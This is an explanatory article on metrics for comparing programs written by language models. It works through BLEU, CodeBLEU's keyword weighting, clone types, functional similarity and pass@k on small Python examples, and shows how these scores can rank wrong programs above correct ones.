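# Code-similarity metrics for comparing programs written by language models: BLEU, CodeBLEU, AST match and data-flow match, and their limits

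## What it means for two programs to be similar

Code-similarity metrics score how closely the source code of one program resembles that of another, without running either program. Researchers use them mostly to grade code written by language models. A metric compares a *candidate*, usually the model's program, with a *reference*, usually a known correct solution to the same task, and returns a number, normally between 0 and 1. BLEU, which was developed for machine translation, counts the short sequences of symbols that the two programs share. CodeBLEU averages BLEU with three other scores, which account for keywords, syntax and the links between variables.

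An alternative is to run the candidate and observe what it does. This gives better evidence but takes more work. Somebody has to write tests, and a function from a real project often won't run by itself because it needs packages, files or a remote service. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build the missing environment for every function they wanted to run. One comparison took an average of two minutes for Python and five for Rust.

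Language models also produce many programs for the same job, which raises the question of how similar those programs are. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) drew 200 programs per problem from Codex, an early code-writing model. Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred, so for many problems some attempts worked and others failed. Many other differences between programs don't affect their behavior. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) call it "program aliasing" when a model spreads its probability over many texts that behave identically.

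Other variants start from an existing program. A model may refactor it (rewrite it without changing what it does), translate it into another language, make it faster or repair it. In automated algorithm search, a model proposes edits to a program, a scoring routine runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. A few hundred rounds produce a large family of related programs, and someone may well want to know how many distinct ideas it contains.

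### Five small programs

The Python function below, called R for "reference", adds up the numbers in a list. It is written with spaces between tokens and without the line breaks and indentation that Python needs.

`def total ( xs ) : s = 0 for x in xs : s = s + x return s`

A *token* is the smallest unit of code with its own role, such as a name, keyword, operator, number or bracket. R has 21 tokens. A program can be treated as a flat sequence of tokens, like the words in a sentence.

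An *abstract syntax tree* shows how the parts of a program nest. The function definition is at the top of R's tree. The assignment `s = 0`, the loop and the return statement are below it, and the loop contains another assignment whose right-hand side is an addition.

*Data flow* describes where a program's values come from. In `s = s + x`, the new value of `s` comes from the old `s` and from `x`, which comes from `xs`. Someone can change a program's layout, and even all its names, and leave the pattern of links between values the same.

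Four variants of R differ from it in four ways:

| | Program | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | `def total ( items ) : acc = 0 for item in items : acc = acc + item return acc` | new names for `xs`, `x` and `s` | same as R |
| V2 | `def total ( xs ) : return sum ( xs )` | built-in function replaces the loop | same as R |
| V3 | `def total ( xs ) : s = 0 for x in xs : s = s - x return s` | `-` for `+` | wrong |
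| V4 | `def total ( xs ) : s = 0 for x in xs : s = s + x return x` | returns `x`, not `s` | wrong |

V3 computes the sum with its sign reversed. V4 computes the sum correctly but returns the last number in the list instead. It crashes on an empty list because `x` never gets a value.

V2 does exactly the same thing as R on lists of integers. With floating-point numbers, the computer's rounded decimals, its result can differ from R's, because Python's `sum` has used a more accurate summation method since version 3.12. A thread on the language's discussion forum, *How to tell sum, in Python 3.12, that it is adding floats?*, gives an example. For the three floats 2⁵³, 1 and 1, `sum` returns 9007199254740994, while adding from left to right, as R does, gives 9007199254740992. Whether two programs do the same thing therefore depends on which inputs are permitted, and here the permitted inputs are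 lists of integers.

### Text, structure, algorithm, behaviour

V1 and R differ in eight of their 21 tokens, yet their trees have the same shape. V2 differs from R in both text and tree. V3 differs from R in only one operator, but that operator makes the program incorrect. So "similar" could mean at least three separate things: likeness of text, of structure, or of input-output behaviour.

A fourth kind of similarity, between structure and behaviour, is similarity of algorithm. A function that split the list in half, summed each half and then added the two results would behave like R but use a different algorithm. *Modeling Functional Similarity in Source Code with Graph-Based Siamese Networks* (2020) gives a less artificial example of two functions that compute the greatest common divisor with completely different algorithms and share no syntax. V2 is hard to classify because its loop is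 inside Python's implementation of `sum`, so someone comparing only the two source texts can't tell whether the algorithm is the same.

Two programs can be very similar in one of these senses and very different in another. *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2025) gives the example of a function that checks whether a text reads the same backwards. It compares characters from the two ends and returns false at the first mismatch. Replacing "not equal" with "equal" in that comparison produces a version whose surface similarity to the original function (the paper's average of a text score and a tree score) is 0.99, but the share of tested inputs on which the two give the same result is 0.00. Another version, which reverses the whole text and compares it with the unreversed text, has a surface similarity of 0.48 but gives the same result as the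 original function on every tested input.

Software engineers had a vocabulary for this long before language models wrote code. They speak of *clones*, pairs of similar fragments, which pile up when programmers copy and paste. Roy and Cordy (2007), in *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research*, sorted them into four types that are still in use:

- Type 1: the fragments are identical except for white space, layout and comments.
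- Type 2: names and literal values may differ as well. V1 is a Type 2 clone of R.
- Type 3: statements differ too, because someone has added, removed or modified some.
- Type 4: the code is different but does the same job. V2 is closest to this.

Only the first two types have clear boundaries. *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) points out that researchers accept the definitions but may disagree on how much syntax a Type 3 pair must share, or how much functionality a Type 4 pair must share. V2 keeps R's first line and replaces the rest, so its classification is debatable.

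Type 2 and Type 3 clones need not behave like the original, because only Type 4 is defined by what the code does. V3 behaves differently from R but is a Type 3 clone, because it modifies one statement. V4 also behaves differently, but its only change is a name, `x` where R has `s`, so by the wording of the definition it is a Type 2 clone, like V1, which preserves R's behaviour.

### Same behaviour, and why nobody can check it in general

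Two programs are *functionally equivalent* if they give the same results on every permitted input. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) also covers programs that never finish, by requiring that for each input either both programs halt with the same output or neither halts. One of its examples is a pair of Fibonacci functions, the first of which returns 0 when `n <= 0` and the second only when `n == 0`. They agree on every ordinary input, but on −1 the first returns 0 while the second calls itself until Python stops it with a recursion error.

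A single such input can prove two programs different, but proving them equivalent is much harder, and no procedure can decide equivalence for every pair. For any program A and input n, one can write a program that runs A on n, discards the result and returns 1, and another that returns 1 immediately. The two are equivalent exactly if A halts on n. A checker that worked on every pair could therefore decide whether any program halts on any input, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

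Miceli Barone and colleagues prove that no tool can always find an input on which two programs differ, even when the programs are already known to differ. If both programs halt on some input with different answers, a search that runs long enough will find it. But for some pairs, on every input that separates them, one program halts and the other runs forever. In general, a search can't determine whether the program still running will ever halt.

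It may still be possible to prove that a particular pair of programs is equivalent. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, gave five language models 200 pairs of equivalent programs and asked for proofs that software could check step by step. The checker accepted 56.4% of the proofs without feedback and 80% after the models revised them using its feedback; the two strongest models passed 97%. The programs were small and written in two purpose-built languages with exactly defined rules. Python's definition is largely prose, which makes a formal proof about ordinary Python code harder even to state.

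Clone researchers faced the same problem. An early definition of Type 4 clones required two fragments to have identical function. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) drops this requirement because identical function is undecidable in general, and requires only that the fragments achieve the same result or perform the same task.

### What people measure instead

The practical substitute is to run both programs on a finite set of inputs and count. *Functional similarity* is the share of tested inputs on which they give the same result. Meeus and colleagues write it, for programs x and y and inputs I₁ to I_N, as

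$$\mathrm{SIM}(x,y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{Exec}(x,I_k)=\mathrm{Exec}(y,I_k)\right]$$

where Exec is whatever comes out of a run and the bold 1 stands for one if the two outcomes match and zero if they don't. Try it with four lists: the empty list, [5], [2, −2] and [1, 2, 3]. R returns 0, 5, 0 and 6. V1 and V2 match it each time and get 1. V3 returns 0, −5, 0 and −6, two matches, so 0.5. V4 crashes on the first list and then returns 5, −2 and 3, which makes 0.25.

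The numbers depend on which lists are tested. V4 agrees with R on every list of length one, so a tester who tried only those would give it a perfect score. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) makes the general point that tests cover finitely many of the possible inputs, and agreement on those does not establish equivalence.

How a study picks its inputs matters. Dristi and Dwyer used a fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs automatically, with 2,000 inputs for each pair of functions and 1,000 for each pair of whole programs. They repeated every run five times and averaged the results. They also checked by hand the rules that kept the inputs valid, such as requiring a sorted list when the task specifies one. Meeus and colleagues asked their agents for only ten inputs per function, but these had to exercise at least 80% of the original's lines and produce at least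 two different outcomes. They counted a pair as functionally similar if it scored 0.8 or higher. With a threshold below 1, two functions can count as similar despite small disagreements, such as one raising an error where the other returns zero, but also despite a rare but serious bug.

Menet and colleagues put similarity and equivalence on one scale by raising the average share of matching test outputs to a power s. At s = 1, the score is plain functional similarity. As s grows, every score below 1 shrinks towards 0, and in the limit only pairs that agree on all the tests still score 1. The tests depend on the task description, so the comparison gives less weight to how the programs behave in cases the description doesn't mention.

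A related measure leaves the reference program out. *Functional correctness* means that a program does what its task asks, and in practice that it passes the task's tests. Its standard summary for language models is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes every test. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n programs for a problem, counting the c that pass, and computing

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

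which they then average over all problems. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k that contain only failures. Suppose a model writes five programs and two pass. There are ten ways to pick two of the five, three of those picks contain only failures, and pass@2 is 0.7. The tempting shortcut takes the success rate of 0.4 and computes 1 − (1 − 0.4)², which gives 0.64; Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. For k = 1 the formula reduces to the plain share of programs that pass. That version remains in use: *CodeForge-MA* (2026) takes pass@1 as its main measure of a code-writing system and keeps CodeBLEU as a side signal during training.

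Pass@k is only as reliable as its tests. HumanEval, the problem set from Chen and colleagues, had an average of 7.7 tests per problem. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) expanded the tests 80-fold and corrected some faulty reference solutions, pass@1 fell by up to 19.3% and pass@100 by up to 28.9%, depending on the model. Some programs that had counted as correct were, like V4, wrong only on inputs that their tests didn't include.

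### Reading the evidence

Researchers evaluate a similarity metric by comparing its scores with something they trust more, such as programmers' ratings or test results. The same few statistics recur in these comparisons.

Correlation measures how far two lists of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no such pattern) to 1. Pearson correlation measures how close the points are to a straight line. Rank correlation uses only the order of the numbers. Spearman's version replaces each number with its rank and then computes Pearson, while Kendall's counts how many pairs of items the two lists put in the same order and how many in the opposite order. Suppose three programs get metric scores of 1, 2 and 3 and ratings of 1, 10 and 100. The orders match, so both rank correlations are 1, but Pearson is about 0.90. Dristi and Dwyer chose Spearman because their scores did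 not follow the bell-shaped normal distribution.

A similarity metric can be used to decide whether two programs are equivalent by classifying every pair that scores above a chosen threshold as equivalent. The *true positive rate* is the share of equivalent pairs classified as equivalent, and the *false positive rate* is the share of non-equivalent pairs classified as equivalent. Both rates are needed to judge the metric, since a threshold low enough to accept every pair makes both 100%. Meeus and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether functions did the same thing. It reached a true positive rate of 68% at a false positive rate of 1%, measured against the results of running the code.

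*AUC*, the area under the curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at all thresholds. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen equivalent pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-equivalent one, with ties counting half. A perfect metric has an AUC of 1, and random scoring has an expected AUC of 0.5. For example, if a metric scored V1 above both wrong programs, V3 and V4, but scored V2 below both, it would get two of the four comparisons between a correct and a wrong program in the right order, for an AUC of 0.5. If it scored both wrong programs above both correct ones, its AUC would be 0.

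## BLEU: counting shared token sequences

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy") in their 2002 paper, *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation*. They developed it because human evaluation of translations was slow and expensive, according to *TensorBLEU* (2025). BLEU counts how many of a translation's words and short phrases also occur in a human translation of the same text. It needs no knowledge of the language beyond where words begin and end, and a computer can calculate it almost instantly.

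Researchers who trained models to write code had the same problem, because programmers can't rate the output of every new version of a model. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) lists thirteen code-generation projects from 2016 to 2022, ten of which reported BLEU scores. *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes BLEU as the most popular measure for code at the time. Exact match, a stricter measure, accepts only programs identical to the reference, so it rejects V1 because its names differ.

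Giving partial credit to programs that fail can also make sense. Evtikhiev and Sokolov compare two failed attempts at removing the `None` values from a dictionary `d`. The first, `print(dict((k,v) for k,v in d.items() if v)))`, has one bracket too many but is otherwise close. The second, `list(d.values())`, is not close. Both fail the tests, but a programmer would much rather start from the first. A text score can in principle distinguish the two.

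### The formula

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive tokens. R has 21 tokens, so it has 21 1-grams, 20 2-grams, 19 3-grams and 18 4-grams. For each n, BLEU computes a precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference.

A plain share would be easy to cheat. A "program" consisting of the token `s` written 21 times would have a perfect 1-gram precision against R, since every one of its tokens occurs there. BLEU therefore *clips* the counts: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. R contains `s` four times, so the precision drops to 4/21. For a candidate C and a reference R,

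$$p_n=\frac{\sum_{g}\min\left(\mathrm{count}_C(g),\,\mathrm{count}_R(g)\right)}{\sum_{g}\mathrm{count}_C(g)}$$

where g runs over the different n-grams in the candidate. The denominator is the candidate's total number of n-grams. (Evtikhiev and Sokolov print the formula with the reference's total there instead, which would make it a recall. The usual definition divides by the candidate's.)

Precision has another weakness, which is that a candidate can raise it by leaving things out. R's first six tokens, `def total ( xs ) :`, have a precision of 1 at every length. The *brevity penalty* deals with this. If c is the length of the candidate in tokens and r the length of the reference, then

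$$\mathrm{BP}=\min\left(1,\;e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

The penalty is 1, and so changes nothing, unless the candidate is shorter than the reference. For those six tokens, it is e^(1 − 21/6), or about 0.08. Long candidates need no separate penalty because their extra tokens already lower the precision.

BLEU multiplies the brevity penalty by the geometric mean of the four precisions:

$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\mathrm{BP}\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}=\mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\right)$$

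A BLEU score lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. The 1-gram precision shows whether the candidate uses the right tokens, and the precisions for longer n-grams show whether those tokens are in the right order. Because BLEU takes the geometric mean of these precisions, one low value reduces the score sharply. Precisions of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.52, and a single precision of zero makes the score zero.

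### The four variants

V3 replaces `+` with `-`. That token belongs to one 1-gram, two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams, none of which match. All the other n-grams match, so the precisions are 20/21, 18/20, 16/19 and 14/18. Their product is 0.561, and its fourth root is 0.87.

V4 returns `x` instead of `s`. The changed token is the last one, so only one n-gram of each length contains it. V4 has three `x` tokens and R has two, so clipping gives the third no credit as a 1-gram. The product of 20/21, 19/20, 18/19 and 17/18 is 17/21, and its fourth root gives a score of 0.95. Ren and colleagues give a very similar example, a function for the mean of an array that returns `x` where the reference returns `y`. Its BLEU score is 95.47 out of 100.

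V2, the correct one-line version, has 11 tokens, eight of which match tokens in R. The name `sum` doesn't occur in R, and the second `(` and `)` don't count because R has only one of each. The longer matches all come from the shared first line. The four precisions have a geometric mean of 0.50, and the brevity penalty, e^(1 − 21/11) or about 0.40, reduces the BLEU score to 0.20.

In V1, the eight new names don't match, but the other 13 tokens do. Only five 2-grams match: `def total`, `total (`, `) :`, `= 0` and `0 for`. Two 3-grams match, `def total (` and `= 0 for`, but no 4-gram does, so V1's BLEU is 0. Replacing the zero count with 0.1, a common remedy, makes the 4-gram precision 0.1/18 and the score 0.10.

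| | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 (wrong, returns `x`) | 20/21 | 19/20 | 18/19 | 17/18 | 1 | 0.95 |
| V3 (wrong, subtracts) | 20/21 | 18/20 | 16/19 | 14/18 | 1 | 0.87 |
| V2 (correct, uses `sum`) | 8/11 | 5/10 | 4/9 | 3/8 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| V1 (correct, renamed) | 13/21 | 5/20 | 2/19 | 0/18 | 1 | 0, or 0.10 smoothed |

Both wrong programs score far above both correct ones, so BLEU has an AUC of 0 on these four programs. Four programs chosen to illustrate a weakness don't show how often it matters in practice. Finding that out requires studies that compare BLEU with test results on real model output.

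BLEU also depends on which program counts as the reference. With V2 as the reference and R as the candidate, the same n-grams match, but they are divided by R's n-gram counts and the brevity penalty no longer applies, so the score is 0.24 instead of 0.20. This makes little difference when one program is a known solution, but with two variants from the same model, neither is the obvious reference.

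### Small edits and renaming

The gap between V3 and V1 follows from the way n-grams overlap. Each token appears in at most n of a program's n-grams, so changing one token breaks at most n of them. In a program of L tokens, each precision is then about 1 − n/L at worst. The average of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5, so BLEU is at worst about 1 − 2.5/L, or about 0.97 for a 100-token program. The longer the program, the less a one-token bug lowers the score, however much it changes the program's behaviour.

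Consistently renaming a variable changes a token everywhere the name occurs, and names occur throughout code. If V1's eight new tokens had been placed at random, about 15% of the 4-grams would have survived (13/21 to the fourth power). None did, because R never goes more than three tokens without one of the renamed variables. Even renaming only R's loop variable `x`, which occurs twice, to `item` lowers the score to 0.74, well below that of V3, which has a wrong operator. Ren and colleagues also give a rename-only example, in which one variable is called `c` instead of `d`. They report its BLEU as 75.71 in their text and 68.14 in a caption. Either figure is low for a program that they say a human expert would give 100.

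Moving tokens around has equally arbitrary effects. Evtikhiev and Sokolov point out that swapping two groups of words in a sentence often leaves the meaning more or less intact, whereas the same operation often makes code invalid. Two edits to R illustrate how little BLEU notices the difference:

- Moving `return s` up, so that it comes before the loop, makes the function return 0 for every list. The BLEU score is 0.85.
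- Writing `s = x + s` instead of `s = s + x` changes nothing for integers. The BLEU score is 0.81.

Some of this is easy to fix. Evtikhiev and Sokolov suggest renaming the variables in both programs by order of appearance before comparing them, so that the first variable in each program gets the same name, as does the second, and so on. V1 then becomes identical to R and scores 1. V3 and V4 still score 0.87 and 0.95, and V2 stays at 0.20 because it differs from R in structure, which renaming doesn't change. AUC on the four variants therefore rises from 0 to 0.5.

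A high score can also come from tokens that carry little information. One of Evtikhiev and Sokolov's tasks is to concatenate the strings in the list `['a', 'b', 'c']`. A weak model answered `set(['a','b','b'])`, which concatenates nothing and gets the list wrong, but the answer still scored 48.09 out of 100. Much of the overlap is brackets, quotation marks and commas. A later variant, CrystalBLEU, discounts this kind of routine overlap.

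### One program or a whole test set

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score whole test sets. The corpus-level score divides the total matches across all candidates by the total n-grams in them. It also sums the lengths across candidates and applies the brevity penalty once. Scoring each candidate separately and averaging gives a different number.

If V1 and V2 are scored as a corpus of two, 21 of their 32 1-grams match, as do 10 of 30 2-grams, 6 of 28 3-grams and 3 of 26 4-grams. Their combined length is 32 tokens, against 42 for two copies of R. The corpus score is 0.20, while the average of their separate unsmoothed scores, 0 and 0.20, is 0.10. Pooling the counts hides V1's zero because V2 contributes matching 4-grams. The difference is usually smaller. *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score* (Lee, Li and colleagues), the BLEU module of NLTK, a popular Python toolkit for language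 processing, includes an example corpus of two sentences where the corpus score is 0.592 and the average is 0.622.

Readers can learn little from either number about how quality varies from one program to the next. Evtikhiev and Sokolov imagine two models that both score 50. Every answer from model A scores 50 and is about as useless as the `set` example, while half of model B's answers score 100 and the other half 0. Most people would prefer model B, which is right half the time. Averages are meaningful only if a ten-point gain represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale, and we have no particular reason to expect that.

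### Why short snippets need smoothing

BLEU is rarely 0 over a large test set, because some candidate almost always shares a 4-gram with its reference, but it is often 0 for a single short snippet. Evtikhiev and Sokolov give the example of a seven-token reference and a candidate that differs only in the fourth token. All four of the candidate's 4-grams contain that token, so it scores 0, the same as a candidate with nothing right. This matters for code because snippets can be very short. Most solutions in CoNaLa, one of the two datasets in their study, are a single line.

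*Smoothing* replaces the zeros with small positive values. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares seven methods. The simplest substitutes a fixed number for a zero count, and 0.1 worked best on the paper's development data. Another adds 1 to both the matches and the totals for every sequence length above 1. A third substitutes 1/2 for the first zero count, 1/4 for the second and so on. These three methods give V1 scores of 0.10, 0.19 and 0.15. If a paper reports BLEU for single programs without naming the smoothing method, its low scores could therefore differ by about a factor of two depending on which method it used.

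Chen and Cherry tested the seven smoothing methods on translations that people had ranked. For translation into English, Kendall's rank correlation between single-sentence BLEU and the human judgments was 0.165 without smoothing and between 0.224 and 0.236 with it. For translation out of English, it rose from 0.119 to between 0.178 and 0.187. Any smoothing was clearly better than none, and the choice of method mattered much less. Even the best correlation was weak, although BLEU was designed for translation.

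Software packages differ in whether they smooth by default. NLTK doesn't, and gives V1 a score that is effectively zero. A modified copy of the same module, *BLEU Score* by Lee, Li and colleagues, which accompanies a version of CodeBLEU on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, replaces zero matches with 0.1 by default. With this copy, snippets of fewer than four tokens score below 1 even when compared with themselves. The statement `x += 1` has three tokens and so no 4-grams. The code counts this as zero matches out of one, smooths it to 0.1, and gives the statement a score of 0.56.

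### What counts as a token

All the scores so far assume that every name, operator and bracket is a separate token. The software may not do this. The codebleu package, an unofficial but easily installed implementation, by default splits a program wherever there is white space, according to PyPI's *CodeBLEU* page. (PyPI is the public index of Python packages.) The example on that page has a space around every bracket and comma, so the default works well there. People don't write Python that way. They write R like this:

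```
def total(xs):
    s = 0
    for x in xs:
        s = s + x
    return s
```

Splitting this at white space gives 16 tokens instead of 21, because `total(xs):` and `xs:` are now single tokens. Comparing this version with the spaced-out version of R gives a BLEU of 0.50, although they are the same program. The formatting difference lowers BLEU far more than V3's bug does.

Even if candidate and reference follow the same layout, the scores change:

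| | Every symbol a token | Ordinary layout, split at white space |
|---|---|---|
| V4 (wrong) | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| V3 (wrong) | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| V2 (correct) | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| V1 (correct, smoothed) | 0.10 | 0.08 |

V2 is affected most. It shrinks to four tokens, `def`, `total(xs):`, `return` and `sum(xs)`, and shares no 3-gram with R. Its brevity penalty falls from 0.40 to 0.05. The ranking of the two correct programs is now reversed, although neither program has changed.

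Translation researchers ran into this problem years earlier. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored the output of one translation system under several common ways of preparing the text. The scores varied by about one point out of 100 on average, and by 1.8 points for German to English, which is more than the improvement many papers claimed. He also couldn't determine which preparation four of seven well-known papers had used. His solution was SacreBLEU, a program that takes unprocessed output, does its own tokenisation and prints a line recording every setting. Replacing rare words with a placeholder in both output and reference had a larger effect, raising one English-to-Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. Renaming variables by order of appearance is the same kind of operation, and although it may well be a good idea for code, scores computed with and without it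 aren't comparable.

The obvious tokeniser for code is the programming language's own, since every compiler or interpreter has to split a program into tokens first. An automatic formatter makes the spacing uniform, so two copies of R will match, but it leaves `total(xs):` as a single token when the text is split at spaces.

### Comments and layout

Microsoft's code for CodeBLEU removes white space from the beginning and end of each program before computing BLEU, but leaves comments in. Suppose a candidate differs from R only by a comment line, `# add up the numbers`, under the first line. The comment adds five tokens that match nothing and separates tokens that are adjacent in R. BLEU falls to 0.73, again below the score of the program that subtracts. A model that comments its code will score lower than one that doesn't, unless the reference has the same comments or someone removes them first.

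Line breaks and indentation have the opposite problem, because splitting at white space discards them even though they carry meaning in Python. If `return s` moves four spaces to the right, it becomes part of the loop, and the function returns after the first number in the list. The changed function agrees with R on only one of the four test lists used earlier, [5], but it has the same tokens as R in the same order, so its BLEU is 1. Python's own tokeniser would distinguish the two programs, because it emits special tokens where the indentation changes. Languages such as Java and C# mark blocks with braces, which are ordinary tokens, so discarding the layout does no harm in those languages.

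### Several references

BLEU can compare a candidate with more than one reference. It then credits an n-gram up to the highest number of times it occurs in any single reference, and r is the length of the reference closest in length to the candidate. More references give the candidate more chances to match, so scores with different numbers of references are not comparable either. In an example from Post, the same English-to-Finnish output scored 22.04 against one reference and 25.25 against two.

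For code, extra references help when a task has a few standard solutions. If both R and V2 serve as references for the summing task, a candidate that uses `sum` gets the full score. V1 still gets 0.10, because neither reference contains its names. Adding V1 as a reference would fix that, but only for programs that use the names `items`, `item` and `acc`. There are too many ways to name the variables to cover them all with references, even if the number of algorithms for a small task is manageable.

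Adding references can also raise the score of a program that uses variable names inconsistently. For example, a candidate might be identical to R except that its first line is `def total ( items ) :`. The loop still refers to `xs`, which is now undefined, so the program stops with an error. This candidate scores 0.87 against R alone and 0.99 when V1 is added as a second reference. V1 matches the new first line, so only one 4-gram in the whole program, `items ) : s`, occurs in neither reference. BLEU checks each n-gram separately and doesn't require the matches to come from the same reference.

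### A relative that counts characters

ChrF, another translation metric, compares runs of one to six characters, ignoring spaces. Its score is 5PR/(4P + R), where precision P is the average share of the candidate's runs found in the reference, and recall R is the average share of the reference's runs found in the candidate. This formula gives recall more weight than precision. As Evtikhiev and Sokolov note, ChrF doesn't depend on a tokeniser, and it gives partial credit when two names share some of their letters, as `item` and `items` do.

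## Which tokens should count more: keyword weights and CrystalBLEU

BLEU gives a closing bracket as much credit as the keyword `for` or the name of a variable. Two later metrics change this in opposite ways. One component of CodeBLEU counts a language's *keywords* (reserved words such as `def`, `for` and `return`) five times as much as other tokens. CrystalBLEU deletes the most frequent token sequences in a language, including the common keywords, before it compares two programs.

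### Five times the weight

Ren and colleagues point out that a programming language has only a small set of keywords, while a natural language has a huge vocabulary, and they find it intuitive that matching a keyword should count more. A stronger argument is that keywords carry much of a program's structure. `for` starts a loop and `return` ends a function, and a programmer can't replace either with a synonym. Variable names are largely a matter of taste, so extra weight on keywords makes a score less sensitive to renaming.

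The *keyword-weighted n-gram match*, as the paper defines it, looks only at single tokens. Each token g has a weight μ(g), which is 5 for keywords and 1 for everything else:

$$\mathrm{BP}\cdot\frac{\sum_{g}\mu(g)\,\min\left(\mathrm{count}_C(g),\,\mathrm{count}_R(g)\right)}{\sum_{g}\mu(g)\,\mathrm{count}_C(g)}$$

BP is BLEU's brevity penalty. R has four keywords (`def`, `for`, `in` and `return`) and 17 other tokens, for a total weight of 37. V1, the renamed version, keeps all four keywords and nine of the other tokens, so it scores (20 + 9)/37, or 0.78, compared with a smoothed BLEU of 0.10. Most of this increase comes from ignoring the longer n-grams, since V1's plain 1-gram precision is 0.62.

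The two wrong programs, V3 and V4, still score highest. Each has one unmatched token, which isn't a keyword, so both score 36/37, or 0.97. V3's wrong operator now lowers the single-token score by 1/37 instead of 1/21. A single-token measure also ignores order, so the faulty version of R with `return s` moved before the loop scores 1.

### What the software computes

The example on PyPI's *CodeBLEU* page compares these two functions:

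- Candidate: `def add ( a , b ) : return a + b`
- Reference: `def sum ( first , second ) : return second + first`

Both functions have 12 tokens and return the same result for any two numbers. Seven tokens match: `def`, `return`, the two brackets, the comma, the colon and the plus sign. Two of the seven are keywords, so the published formula gives (10 + 5)/(10 + 10) = 15/20 = 0.75. The page reports 0.1109, along with a BLEU of 0.1041.

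The BLEU figure is easy to reproduce. Only two 2-grams match, `) :` and `: return`, and only one 3-gram, `) : return`. No 4-gram matches, so smoothing replaces the zero with 0.1:

$$\left(\frac{7}{12}\cdot\frac{2}{11}\cdot\frac{1}{10}\cdot\frac{0.1}{9}\right)^{1/4}\approx 0.104$$

Putting the weighted value of 0.75 in place of 7/12 and leaving the rest alone gives the other figure:

$$\left(\frac{15}{20}\cdot\frac{2}{11}\cdot\frac{1}{10}\cdot\frac{0.1}{9}\right)^{1/4}\approx 0.111$$

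The package therefore seems to compute BLEU a second time, with weights on single tokens only. Its developers built on Microsoft's CodeBLEU code, and a copy of that code in Salesforce's *CodeT5*, the repository of a language model for code, works this way. The copy's function for this component takes the geometric mean over all four n-gram lengths and applies the weights only when n is 1. The five-to-one ratio matches Microsoft's published *calc code bleu*, the script that combines the four components, which gives keywords a weight of 1 and other tokens 0.2.

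The fourth root removes most of the effect of weighting. In the example, weighting raises the 1-gram value by 29% but the final score by only 6.5%. Even doubling the 1-gram value would raise the score by only 19%.

The code also departs from the paper by dividing by the number of n-grams in the reference instead of the candidate. This makes the component a recall, and the function's name, `modified_recall`, suggests that the change was deliberate. Another difference, apparently accidental, is in the brevity penalty, which should compare the candidate's length with the reference's. The program stores each reference as a pair (its tokens and their weights) and uses the length of the pair, which is always 2, so the penalty never affects a candidate of two or more tokens. Short candidates still lose credit because recall falls when they leave things out, but long candidates lose nothing for their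 extra tokens. For example, a candidate that contains R twice in a row has a BLEU of 0.48 but a keyword-weighted score of 1.

For the four variants, the scores are:

| | BLEU (smoothed) | Keyword-weighted, as published | Keyword-weighted, as computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 (wrong, returns `x`) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| V3 (wrong, subtracts) | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| V2 (correct, uses `sum`) | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
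| V1 (correct, renamed) | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

The last column nearly matches the first. V2 differs a little, mostly because of the missing brevity penalty. By default, each of CodeBLEU's four components has a weight of a quarter, so two nearly identical scores make up half of the total weight. The add/sum pair gets a CodeBLEU of 0.55, but would get 0.71 with the published formula.

Ren and colleagues probably used the four-length version. For their rename-only example, they report a keyword-weighted score of 76.46, barely above the BLEU of 75.71 in their text, whereas a single-token measure should have been well above BLEU. Their other worked example has a real keyword error, `float` where the reference has `int`, along with three other differences. Its keyword-weighted score is 74.91 and its BLEU is 75.43, so the extra penalty for the wrong type is about half a point out of 100.

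The CodeBLEU paper also correlated each component with programmers' ratings. The keyword-weighted score correlated slightly less well than BLEU on generating code from descriptions (0.960 against 0.967) and on translating Java to C# (0.934 against 0.940). It correlated better on fixing bugs (0.985 against 0.923), which the paper suggests may be because many of the bugs in that dataset are wrong names or keywords. With only three or four systems per task, these differences are weak evidence for or against the weights.

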